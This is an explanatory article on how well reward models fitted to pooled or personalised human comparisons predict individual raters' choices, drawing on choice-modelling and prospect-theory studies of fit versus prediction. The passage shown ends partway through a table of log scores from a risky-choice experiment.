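# How well reward models fitted to human comparisons predict individual raters' choices

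## What does it mean to predict one rater's choices?

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judgement. They ask people, called raters, to compare responses written by a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT), and fit a reward model so that preferred responses score higher. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

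Raters disagree with one another, but the usual procedure pools their comparisons and fits the reward model as if one average person had made them all. Some researchers now build reward models with separate parameters for each rater. Whether those parameters help to predict what a given person will choose next is an empirical question. It is easy to confuse with related questions, because people use "prediction" to mean several different things.

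### From choices to scores

Each training record contains a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the one the rater preferred. A personalised model also needs a code that distinguishes one rater from another. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that this requirement is easy to meet, since whoever collects the comparisons already has that information.

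The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links scores to choices. It makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference in their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, this means maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to those choices.

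### One model for everyone, or something for each rater

A pooled model has one set of parameters, fitted to all raters' data together. Barreto and colleagues show that it estimates the raters' average opinion about each pair. In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can vary its answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

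The smallest change that adapts a reward model to one rater is an offset, a number added to every score the model predicts for that rater. It accounts for how generous or strict the rater is overall. The offset cancels out in a comparison because it shifts both responses' scores equally, so it can help only in predicting ratings, such as 78 out of 100.

A scale multiplies a rater's scores instead. With a scale of 2, the probability of 0.69 above rises to 0.83, and with a scale of 0.25 it falls to 0.55. Because a positive scale never changes which response scores higher, it can represent how decisive or erratic a rater is, but not what the rater likes.

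To represent different tastes, the model needs a set of weights for each rater. It scores each response on several features, and a rater's reward is the weighted sum of those scores. Suppose response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while response B scores 0 for detail and 1.5 for warmth. A rater with weights of 1 on detail and 0.5 on warmth gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.75, and so chooses A with probability 0.78. For a rater with weights of 0.3 and 1, the rewards are 0.6 and 1.5, and the probability of choosing A is 0.29. Barreto and colleagues use this form, as does *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). In both, all raters share the features, which the model learns from everyone's choices, and only the weights are personal. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) also splits each rater's weights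 into a common part and a personal deviation. The common part gives the shared direction, which is the component of the reward that is the same for all raters. Setting every deviation to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population.

The most individualized approach trains a separate model on each rater's comparisons. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare such models with designs that put the rater's ID before the prompt, or that learn a short list of numbers for each rater and feed it in with the text. A separate model can represent almost any taste, but it has only one person's data to learn from. When data are scarce, statisticians usually pull individual estimates toward the group average, a method called shrinkage.

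### Four prediction tasks

Someone who runs a chatbot for millions of people may only want to know what share of them would choose A. An estimate of that share can be accurate without predicting what any particular person would choose.

A different task is to predict a rater's next choice from the choices they have already made. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) call this a conditional forecast in *Model fit vs prediction performance*. They work in choice modelling, the study of how people choose between options such as travel modes. Researchers in this field usually use a mixture model, in which tastes vary across people according to an estimated distribution. A conditional forecast uses Bayes' theorem to update that distribution for one person, giving more weight to tastes that make their earlier choices more likely.

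A new rater has no earlier choices with which to update the forecast, so it has to average over the whole distribution of tastes, perhaps adjusted for age or income. Hess and van Cranenburgh call this an unconditional forecast. They add that analysts usually make unconditional forecasts even for people whose earlier choices they have on file.

The remaining, intermediate task is to predict the choices of a new rater who has made a few comparisons. The forecast is again conditional on the rater's earlier choices, but there are few of these, and the features or the distribution of tastes come entirely from other people. The number of comparisons varies widely between studies. Eldagla and colleagues give their model between 5 and 50 pairs from each new rater, while Dong and colleagues give theirs 30, 100 or 300.

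A model can be perfect at the population task and still do badly at the personal ones. In the invented data below, five raters judge the same four pairs, and A is the longer response in every pair.

| Rater | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pooled model: probability of A | Rater-specific model: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | A | A | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Ben | A | A | A | B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
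| Chloe | A | A | B | A | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Dev | B | B | A | A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Eli | B | B | B | B | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Share choosing A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both models get the share exactly right on every pair, so no measurement of shares could tell them apart. The pooled model always ranks the longer response higher, which is correct for 12 of the 20 choices, including all of Ana's, half of Dev's and none of Eli's. The rater-specific model gets 16 right, if a probability of 0.5 counts as right half the time.

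The numbers in the last column come from the same choices they are supposed to explain. We can't tell from them whether Eli would take the shorter response on a fifth pair, which is what matters for prediction.

### Measures of success

Fit is how well a model accounts for the data used to estimate it, usually measured by the log-likelihood. Adding parameters nearly always improves fit, and a model that has memorised its training pairs has excellent fit. Hess and van Cranenburgh use "fit" only for the quantity maximised during estimation, and use "score" when they evaluate the same model on any other data.

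Papers on personalised reward models most often report held-out accuracy. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines it as the proportion of evaluation pairs for which the model assigns the chosen response the higher reward. Only the ranking affects this measure, so giving the chosen response a probability of 0.51 counts the same as giving it 0.99, and a rater's (positive) scale has no effect. Averages over raters can also hide poor accuracy for individual raters. In the table, the pooled model's 60% includes a rater for whom it is always wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore report accuracy for each person as well as the mean.

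The log score is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the rater made. A perfect score is zero, and a coin toss scores −0.69. On the invented data, the pooled model scores −0.67, hardly better than a coin toss, and the rater-specific model scores −0.41. The log score rewards well-judged probabilities. If a rater picks A in 70% of comparisons of a certain kind, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 for A both have a held-out accuracy of 70%, but the first scores −0.61 on average and the second scores −0.76, which is worse than a coin toss.

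Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared gap between a prediction and the outcome. When the prediction is a probability and the outcome is coded as 1 or 0, this error is also lower when the probabilities are more accurate. In the table, it is 0.49 for the pooled model and 0.36 for the other. Researchers also apply it to shares and ratings, where it needs careful interpretation. If one rater's marks cluster around 85 and another's around 40, adding an offset for each rater will greatly reduce the error on ratings, but it will not improve predictions of which of two responses either rater prefers.

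### Which data to hold back

A test on held-out data measures how well a model handles whatever was new in those data. The tester has to keep some raters out of training entirely to measure how well the model predicts the choices of people it has no data on. If the aim is to predict new choices by raters the model has already seen, some of each rater's choices go into training and others into the test. Barreto and colleagues call this second kind of prediction intra-user generalisation, and use inter-user generalisation for prediction across the whole population, including people who gave no training data.

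Hess and van Cranenburgh's design covers both. They divide people at random into five groups, estimate the model on four and leave out the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been left out once. For everyone in the estimation groups, they also hold back the final four trips in a travel survey and the last of six tasks in a vaccine survey. Work on reward models has a similar convention. Bose and colleagues and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) split raters into equal groups of "seen" and "unseen" people, train on the seen group, then give the model a little data from each unseen person and test it on the rest of that person's choices.

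Splitting the data by prompt prevents a different error. Four responses to one prompt yield six pairs. If five of those pairs are in the training data, the sixth is easy to predict because the model has already been trained on the rater's opinion of both responses. Eldagla and colleagues therefore hold out whole conversation turns instead of single pairs. When many raters judge the same prompt, information also leaks between raters. A model fitted to nine raters' verdicts on a pair can often predict the tenth's by following the majority, which has little to do with the tenth rater. Testing whether a rater's parameters apply to new material therefore requires prompts that no rater judged in the training data.

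### The two human datasets

*PRISM-X* (2026) remarks that few datasets have the features that personalised preference learning requires. Two sets of human choices carry much of the evidence.

The older one is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries, of whom 1,396 appear in the conversation data. Participants wrote their own prompts and were encouraged to raise their values or controversial subjects in some conversations. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which offered two responses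 at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored responses.

Kirk and colleagues concede that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Reward modellers mostly convert the scores into pairs, but they use different rules. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), for example, drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. The number of comparisons per person in PRISM therefore varies from paper to paper, but it is always small. The median participant rated 19 turns across six conversations.

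*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers told raters to follow their own opinion in picking the best of four responses. To give raters something to disagree about, they prompted a language model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries.

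The median rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. The busiest completed 249 conversations, which is at least about 500 choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, whereas nearly every prompt in PRISM has a single rater. For those 2,582 prompts, a researcher can compare the predicted share of raters who prefer a response with the actual share, and can see where two people disagree about the same responses.

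## Why can a model fit the data far better yet predict single choices no better?

A model that lets tastes differ between people nearly always fits their recorded choices better than a pooled model. Researchers who study travel and consumer choices often pick such models for this reason, but several have found that the better fit does not bring better forecasts. Hess and van Cranenburgh offered an explanation in a paper first titled *Flexibility without foresight* (October 2025) and revised in November 2026.

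Their simplest example is a population with two equally common types. When offered two options, people of one type pick option one 90% of the time, while people of the other type pick it only 10% of the time. A mixture model with exactly these two types can only predict a stranger's single choice by averaging the two probabilities: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A pooled model also predicts 0.5.

The two models make different predictions when the same person chooses twice. Under the pooled model, the two choices are independent coin tosses, so they match with probability 0.5. Under the mixture, they match with probability 0.82 because most people repeat the option that their type prefers. In data from this population, about 82% of people would make the same choice twice. The mixture would therefore fit much better, but it would still predict a stranger's choice no better than chance.

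### Two ways to score the same choices

Choice modellers mostly use two kinds of mixture. In a mixed logit, the weights people put on cost, travel time and other attributes vary continuously across the population, for example following a bell curve. A latent class model divides the population into a few classes, each with its own weights, as in the example. Both usually start from the logit rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Fitting either model estimates how tastes are distributed across the population, not each person's own weights.

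Write β for a person's tastes, and P₁(β), P₂(β) and so on for the probabilities that someone with those tastes would make the first, second and later choices that this person actually made. Write E[ ] for the average over the estimated distribution of tastes. The usual way to score a person's T choices is the panel likelihood:

L(panel) = E[P₁(β) × P₂(β) × … × P_T(β)]

It multiplies the probabilities first and averages afterwards, which amounts to assuming that one set of tastes lies behind all of a person's choices. The cross-sectional likelihood averages first and multiplies afterwards, as if a different stranger had made each choice:

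L(cross-sectional) = E[P₁(β)] × E[P₂(β)] × … × E[P_T(β)]

If someone from the two-type population picks option one twice, the panel likelihood is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, and the cross-sectional likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A pooled model has nothing to average over, so both formulas give the same likelihood.

Analysts normally estimate a mixture by maximising the panel likelihood, then usually test it with unconditional forecasts. The total log score of those forecasts equals the logarithm of the cross-sectional likelihood, so analysts usually fit the model to one likelihood and judge it by the other.

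### The panel likelihood as a chain of forecasts

The panel likelihood also measures how well the model forecasts choices, but these forecasts use the person's earlier choices. To see this, let A₀ = 1, let A₁ be the average of P₁(β), let A₂ be the average of P₁(β) × P₂(β), and so on up to A_T, which is the panel likelihood.

After a person's first t − 1 choices, Bayes' theorem reweights each possible set of tastes by how probable it made those choices. Dividing by A with subscript t − 1 makes the new weights add up to one. The average of P_t(β) under the new weights is the conditional forecast of choice t, and it equals A_t divided by the A before it. Multiplying these ratios together gives

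(A₁/A₀) × (A₂/A₁) × … × (A_T/A_{T−1}) = A_T

because every term in the middle cancels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The panel log-likelihood is therefore the sum of the log scores of a series of conditional forecasts, each using all the choices before it.

In the two-type population, the first forecast for the person who keeps picking option one is 0.5. After they pick it once, the probability that they belong to the type that likes it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the forecast for their second choice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The product of the two forecasts is 0.41, as before. After a second choice of option one, the forecast for the third is 0.89, so most of the change in the forecast comes from the first choice.

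Hess and van Cranenburgh call the gap between the panel and cross-sectional log-likelihoods "choice consistency". It equals the log of the ratio of the conditional forecast to the unconditional one, summed over every choice after the first. For the person who picks option one twice, it is log(0.82/0.5), or 0.49. For someone who picks each option once, it is log(0.18/0.5), or −1.02. Since 82% of people repeat their first choice, the average is about 0.22 per person. The order of the choices doesn't affect the total, so consistency measures how much a person's choices resemble each other, whether or not earlier choices influence later ones.

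The gain in fit from a mixture then splits into two parts:

fit gain = choice consistency + realised heterogeneity

Realised heterogeneity is the mixture's cross-sectional log-likelihood minus the pooled model's log-likelihood. It measures how much better the mixture predicts choices taken one at a time, and it is the only part of the gain in fit that improves unconditional forecasts. In the two-type population, both models give a probability of 0.5, so realised heterogeneity is zero and the whole gain is consistency. With real data it may be positive, because averaging over different tastes can produce choice probabilities that no single set of weights would produce.

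### How a mixture can do worse than a pooled model

So far the mixture has predicted strangers' choices at least as well as the pooled model has, but it can do worse if its assumptions about tastes are wrong.

The spread of tastes in a mixture determines both how much people differ and how strongly each person's choices resemble one another. One spread would be right for both if stable tastes with the assumed distribution had produced the data. But people also repeat choices for other reasons. For example, someone who drives to work in the morning will normally drive home. A mixture with no term for this can reproduce the repetition only through a wider spread of tastes, which raises the panel likelihood.

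The wider spread can make forecasts of single choices worse. Suppose everyone's score for the car is 2 points higher than for the bus, which gives a probability of 0.88 for the car. If the estimation wrongly splits the population into halves with differences of 4 and 0, the average difference is still 2, but the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, which average only 0.74. Changes in the other parameters can offset some of this error, but not necessarily all of it.

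The panel estimate of the spread of tastes can also be too narrow for single choices. This tends to happen when tastes change from one occasion to the next, because a person's choices then resemble each other less than they would if tastes were stable.

A more flexible distribution of tastes helps only partly, because it cannot represent habit and the model may also lack the characteristics that people care about. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2026) show that, in general, a mixture that is linear in the characteristics can reproduce every possible pattern of individual rankings only if the number of characteristics is at least the number of alternatives minus one. In their sales data, two characteristics describe four DVDs, so the model cannot produce half of the possible rankings, whatever distribution of tastes the analyst chooses.

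### Trips and vaccines

Hess and van Cranenburgh measured both parts of the fit gain in two datasets. In the first, a smartphone app tracked 373 people, who made 11,022 trips by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. In the second, 2,147 people in the UK answered six questions early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each question offered free and paid versions of two hypothetical vaccines, or no vaccine. The researchers held back each person's final choices, which left a median of 23 trips or five vaccine choices per person for estimation. They averaged the results over five splits of the sample.

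They estimated seven mixtures on each dataset: mixed logits, latent class models with three classes, and "logit mixed logits", whose taste distribution can take many more shapes. Some versions included gender, age and income. The pooled benchmark for the trips was an ordinary logit. For the vaccines it was a nested logit, which treats the four vaccine options as closer substitutes for each other than for no vaccine. They estimated each mixture once with the panel likelihood and once with the cross-sectional likelihood, which gives fourteen pairs across the two datasets.

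The table shows the results in log-likelihood points for the versions without personal characteristics. The last column is realised heterogeneity as a share of the fit gain.

| Data | Mixture | Fit gain over pooled model | Choice consistency | Realised heterogeneity | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | Mixed logit | 986 | 1,114 | −128 | −13% |
| Trips | Latent class | 684 | 717 | −32 | −5% |
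| Trips | Logit mixed logit | 1,057 | 1,071 | −14 | −1% |
| Vaccines | Mixed nested logit | 1,475 | 1,375 | 100 | 7% |
| Vaccines | Latent class | 1,280 | 1,225 | 55 | 4% |
| Vaccines | Logit mixed logit | 1,640 | 1,501 | 139 | 8% |

Consistency made up more than 90% of the fit gain in all fourteen pairs, and more than 100% in the seven pairs for trips. There the mixtures predicted single choices worse than the pooled model even on the data used to estimate them. (For the logit mixed logit in the table, the shortfall was too small to be sure of: it was better than the pooled model on two of the five splits.)

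The same thing happened with new people. The mixed logit fitted the trips 986 points better than the pooled logit, but for people left out of the estimation it gave the chosen mode an average probability of 0.739, against 0.778 for the pooled logit. This gap probably makes the mixed logit look worse than it is, because the average probability of the chosen option can be higher for overconfident forecasts. If someone picks A 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 for A scores 0.66 on average, while the correct forecast of 0.7 scores only 0.58. On the log score, which does not have this flaw, the mixed logit was only slightly worse, at −0.450 against −0.440, and was behind on four of the five splits. On the vaccine data, the two models were level on average probability for new people, and the mixed logit was slightly ahead on the log score, at −1.284 against −1.301. So there is strong evidence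 that the extra fit brought little or no benefit, but only weaker evidence, from one dataset, that it did harm.

Tastes in the travel data differed in ways that matter for single choices. When estimated on the cross-sectional likelihood, the same mixed logit gave new people's choices an average probability of 0.781 and a log score of −0.424, both better than the pooled model's. On the single choices in the estimation data, the mixed logit could score up to 115 points above the pooled model. The panel estimates scored 243 points below that best case, and so 128 points below the pooled model.

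The estimated spread of preferences across people suggests where the loss came from. The model has a constant for each travel mode, which represents a person's liking for that mode apart from its time and cost. The standard deviation of the bus constant across people was 2.7 under panel estimation and 0.02 under cross-sectional estimation. Panel estimation accounted for people who kept taking the same mode by giving them widely differing attitudes to buses, but estimation from single trips found almost no such differences.

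To check whether chance could explain the loss, Hess and van Cranenburgh generated twenty artificial datasets from the mixed logit fitted on one split and estimated the models again. The model's assumptions hold in those datasets by construction, and panel estimation lost 34 points on average and at most about 46. On the real data for that split, it lost 242. The assumed structure of tastes was therefore wrong, although the simulation cannot show in what way. Adding a person's previous choice to the model to account for habit, which was tried on one split, removed only about a fifth of the consistency and made the loss larger.

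Realised heterogeneity also depends on how many trips are recorded for each person. When the researchers re-estimated the models using only each person's last 2, 5, 10 or 15 estimation trips, it was positive for short records and fell as they grew longer. It turned negative between 10 and 15 trips for the mixed logit and at somewhat longer records for latent class. With more choices per person, the similarity between those choices has more influence on the panel likelihood, and the estimates move further from those that suit single choices.

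One result favoured the mixtures. The last vaccine question was the same for everyone and combined long waits for the free vaccines with high fees for the paid ones, which put it at the edge of the range covered by the other questions. Of the respondents, 72% chose a free vaccine, as the mixed nested logit predicted, while the pooled model predicted 83%. But this was a single question testing predictions of population shares, and in the travel data the mixtures predicted the shares of new people's trips less accurately than the pooled logit.

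### What a person's history adds

A mixed logit can predict single choices better than a pooled logit when it uses the person's past choices. For people in the estimation sample, Hess and van Cranenburgh updated the taste distribution with each person's recorded trips and forecast the final four. The average probability that the mixed logit gave to the chosen mode rose from 0.735 to 0.857. The pooled logit stayed at 0.774 because it has no distribution to update. The gain from personal history is therefore 12 percentage points over the mixed logit's own unconditional forecast and 8 over the pooled logit, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to replace a pooled model.

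Much of this gain required only a short history. For people outside the fitting data, observing one trip raised the mixed logit's average probability by 0.062, and observing three raised it by 0.089. The average probability on the fourth trip was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the pooled model. Each further trip added less, and the probability levelled off at around twenty trips.

On the vaccine data, using a person's five earlier answers raised the average probability given to their sixth choice from 0.33 to 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the pooled model. The log score also improved, from −1.315 to −1.080, so the gain did not come only from bolder forecasts. The logit mixed logit gained as much in average probability, but its log score was only −1.170 because it more often gave the chosen option a very low probability. Its extra flexibility gave it the best fit but did not improve the conditional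 forecasts.

On the travel data, the pooled logit gave the highest average probability without a history, and the mixed logit gave the lowest. With a history, the mixed logit and logit mixed logit ranked highest and the pooled logit ranked lowest.

Personal characteristics improved predictions much less than past choices did. Adding gender, an indicator for being over 60 and another for high income raised the mixed logit's average probability for the modes new people chose from 0.739 to 0.745. When the forecast already used a person's past choices, these characteristics added at most 0.006 in either dataset. Adding them also lowered the pooled logit's log score for new people from −0.440 to −0.589, because on one of the five splits a few people with an unusual combination of characteristics received probabilities below one in a million for the mode they chose.

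Models that used people's past choices may have predicted better without learning their true tastes. Past trips predict future ones partly because people make return journeys, live near a bus stop or have no car. These regularities help prediction, but they may not hold when a person's circumstances change. The vaccine survey is clearer evidence of tastes, because its hypothetical options did not depend on such practical constraints.

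### Earlier findings and the case for overfitting

These results agree with earlier studies, most of which Hess and van Cranenburgh review. Cherchi and Cirillo compared pooled and mixed logits in 2010 on simulated data and a six-week travel diary, and found that the panel version of the mixed logit fitted much better but predicted no better. Fox found in 2015 that mixed logits estimated on the cross-sectional likelihood did not carry over better to a later period either, although improving the attributes in a model could help. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred models in 2024, and the mixed logit was the weakest of the three choice models they included. They suspected that the cause was averaging over tastes when predicting. The consistency formula gives the amount that this averaging loses.

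The same pattern appears in forecasts of real changes. *Forecasting vs. observed outturn* (2009) estimated several models of travel between islands and compared their predictions with what travellers did two years later, after a fast ferry had changed the market. A simple logit in which tastes varied only with observable factors gave the best forecasts.

Hess and van Cranenburgh report that Danaf, Becker and colleagues, in *Online discrete choice models* (2019), improved forecasts by taking account of a person's earlier choices, but that without those choices mixtures had no clear advantage over models without mixing. In *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models* (2021), Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues let tastes vary from one choice to the next as well as between people. This took at least seven times as much computation and did not significantly improve predictions for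 individuals, even in simulations where tastes varied a lot within each person.

The main rival explanation is overfitting, in which a flexible model picks up accidents of the training data that do not recur. Zhao, Yan and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after finding that a mixed logit fitted much better than a pooled one but predicted held-out choices less accurately. An early version of their study, *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018), describes the data as 8,141 choices by 1,163 staff and students at the University of Michigan, who each considered up to seven hypothetical commutes. It also gives the usual argument that a more complex model fits better but may be more sensitive to small fluctuations in the data.

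Hess and van Cranenburgh reply that the gap exists without any overfitting. It appears in the two-type example, where the probabilities are correct by assumption and nothing is estimated. The gap also doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and its expected total doesn't shrink as each person makes more choices, whereas an error caused by too little data should shrink. An overfitted model should also do well on its training data, but in their travel results the mixtures did worse than the pooled logit on their own training choices, taken one at a time.

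Another possible, simpler reason for the Michigan result is that the researchers predicted each person's choices from the population's average tastes, not from that person's other choices. The study describes splitting the whole dataset at random into ten parts, without keeping each person's choices together. Most people would then have had choices in both the training and test data, so the researchers could have used a person's training choices to predict their test choices. Colias, Park and Horn (2023), in *Optimizing B2B Product Offers with Machine Learning, Mixed Logit, and Nonlinear Programming*, think the researchers used the population average instead, though the published article on the Michigan study does not discuss the point. In their own work on sales offers, Colias and colleagues estimated parameters for each customer. The resulting forecasts compared well with those from a random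 forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, though the forest was still more accurate.

Overfitting is a separate problem that can make predictions worse in any model that estimates many parameters from few choices.

### A case where separate parameters helped

Ren, Chow and Bansal (2023), in *Nonparametric mixed logit model with market-level parameters estimated from market share data*, report a large improvement on new data from giving each group of travellers its own parameters, a method called GLAM logit. They started with 53.55 million synthetic trips, which a data company had generated from census, mobile phone and other records to represent one day of travel in New York State. They sorted the trips by origin, destination and type of traveller (low-income, not low-income, senior or student) into 120,740 groups, or "markets", and gave each its own set of 12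 parameters.

The researchers trained the model on 80% of the markets and tested it on the rest by measuring the overlap between the predicted and actual shares of six travel modes. If the true split between two modes is 60:40 and the model predicts 70:30, the overlap is 90%. On the new markets, GLAM logit's overlap was 81.8%, compared with 65.3% for the next-best model, a mixed logit for market data, and 55.0% for a pooled logit. The study therefore tested the population task, one small population at a time, and a model can do well on that task without predicting any individual's choice. GLAM logit assumes that everyone within a market has the same tastes.

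A market left out of training has no parameters of its own, however, so the method borrowed them from the three nearest training markets with the same type of traveller, with distance based on where trips began and ended. One can infer a good deal about how people travel from where they live and where they are going. The separate parameters helped because the researchers knew something about each new market that linked it to markets they had already observed. The rival models also took account of the type of traveller but did not borrow from neighbouring markets, so some of the 16-point advantage may come from using location rather than from having separate parameters.

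GLAM logit overfit the training markets, scoring 96.4% on them, almost 15 points higher than on new ones. The researchers also used the test markets to choose the number of neighbours and one other setting, which would have raised the test score a little. But even the worst combination of settings they tried scored 77.1%, far above the best competing model.

### Raters without a history

The split of the fit gain is a mathematical identity that holds for any distribution of tastes and any rule that turns tastes into choice probabilities, including the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model with rater-specific terms can therefore fit a set of comparisons much better than a pooled one simply because it captures how alike each rater's choices are. This does not help predict a single choice by a new rater about whom nothing is known.

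Suppose a reward model gives each rater their own weights, which vary symmetrically around an average, as in a normal distribution. For a rater with no history, the model averages its predictions over all possible weights. The resulting probability of choosing a response is above 0.5 exactly when the average weights favour that response, so the model picks the same winner in every pair as it would using only the average weights. Its probabilities may be closer to 0.5, which affects the log score, but its held-out accuracy on such raters will be the same as with the average weights alone.

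Rater-specific terms can help only when the system knows something about the rater. This could be the rater's earlier comparisons, as with the observed trips, or a characteristic that connects the rater to other people, as location did for the markets in New York. The transport numbers are a poor guide to how much these terms would help with chatbots, because travellers choose repeatedly between the same six modes, while chatbot users see new text every time. Knowing one comparison may therefore help much less in predicting the next.

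Overfitting is also a bigger concern for reward models than it was for Hess and van Cranenburgh. The panel likelihood averages over a person's possible tastes and forecasts each choice only from that person's earlier choices. Many personalised reward models instead estimate a single best set of weights for each rater from the same comparisons the weights are then used to explain. Their fit to the training data can therefore reflect overfitting as well as consistency in each rater's choices.

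A developer can separate these effects by scoring the same held-out comparisons twice, first with each rater's own weights and then with an average over the other raters' weights. The second score shows how well the model would predict a new rater's choices, and the difference between the scores shows how much knowing the rater improves prediction.

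## Do individually fitted parameters predict people's choices in experiments?

Some of the clearest tests of individually fitted models come from research in psychology and economics on risky choice, in which people choose between lotteries for money. A researcher fits a model to each person's choices, asks the same people to choose again a week later, and checks how well each person's parameters predict the new choices. The new lotteries resemble the old ones, and each person may supply more than a hundred choices for fitting, far more than the median rater in PRISM or Community Alignment supplies.

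### Prospect theory and its parameters

Many of these studies use cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Suppose someone must choose between a 90% chance of €100 and a 10% chance of €1,000. The theory first converts money into subjective value. A gain of x has the value x^α, where α is usually below 1, so each extra euro adds less value than the one before. A loss of x has the value −λx^α. The number λ measures loss aversion: when it is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. The theory also converts each probability p into a decision weight, for example with the formula

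w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When γ is below 1, the person gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A higher δ raises all the weights.

In *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) fitted this version to 64 people. When they fitted each person separately, the average values for gains were α = 0.53, γ = 0.68 and δ = 0.95. For someone with these values, €1,000 is worth only 3.4 times as much as €100, a 10% chance counts as 18%, and a 90% chance counts as 81%. Multiplying value by weight gives 9.3 for a 90% chance of €100 and 6.8 for a 10% chance of €1,000. This person therefore leans toward the €100 lottery, although the other pays more on average.

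The Bradley–Terry model then turns the difference between the two lotteries' values into the probability of choosing one over the other, using a personal scale θ that psychologists call choice sensitivity. Scheibehenne and Pachur let γ and δ differ between gains and losses, so each person had seven parameters.

Different combinations of these parameters can predict almost the same choices. Without probability weighting, a person with α = 0.5 and θ = 0.2 and a person with α = 0.6 and θ = 0.147 both choose the likely €100 with probability 0.76. If all the prizes shrink to a tenth, the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.57, and it would take a few thousand answers to tell the two people apart. The higher α increases the differences in value, but the lower θ mostly offsets the increase. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's data, the estimates of the group averages of α and θ had a correlation of −0.92, so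 the choices determined the combination of the two parameters much more precisely than either one alone.

Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, describe the same difficulty for prospect theory. Under a wide range of parameter values, either lottery in a pair can have a reasonably high probability of being chosen, so each added parameter makes the others harder to estimate. Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012), in *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*, estimated the parameters of 86 people twice, a month apart. The group averages were very stable, but the parameters of a third of the individuals changed significantly. They also warn that parameter sets that look different may imply very similar preferences. This is a bigger problem for a psychologist who wants to interpret α than for someone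 who only wants to predict choices, since confusing two parameter sets does little harm if both predict the same choices.

### Predicting choices a week later

The 64 people came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Cognitive models of risky choice* (Glöckner and Pachur, 2012), on whether individually fitted parameters are stable enough to improve prediction. In each of two sessions a week apart, the participants chose one lottery from each of 138 pairs, 38 of which appeared in both sessions. The outcomes ranged from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200. After each session the researchers played out one of the chosen lotteries and paid the participant in proportion to the result.

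Prospect theory predicted individuals' choices better with personal parameters than with fixed ones. With personal parameters, it also beat several rules of thumb and expected value theory, which assumes that people pick whatever pays more on average. All the parameters correlated across the two sessions, especially in a simple version of the theory. This suggests that the parameters were stable, but not that the simple version also predicted choices better.

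In the comparison with fixed parameters, the less accurate models had no parameters that the researchers could adjust to the participants. Individually fitted parameters may have predicted better partly because they captured what these 64 people had in common, which a single model fitted to the whole group would also have captured.

In their reanalysis, Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted each person's first-session choices in two ways. Independent estimation uses only that person's choices, while hierarchical estimation also estimates how the parameters vary across the group and shrinks each person's values toward the group average. They applied both methods to prospect theory and to the transfer-of-attention-exchange model (TAX), which has four parameters and assumes that people shift attention from a lottery's better outcomes to its worse ones, or the reverse. They then compared how well each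 person's own parameters and a single set of group averages predicted choices in the second session.

The table converts their results into the log score per choice, where values closer to zero are better.

| Parameters used for the forecast | Prospect theory | TAX |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own, hierarchical | −0.51 | −0.53 |
| Person's own, independent | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Group average, hierarchical | −0.53 | −0.55 |
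| Average of the independent estimates | −0.68 | −0.76 |
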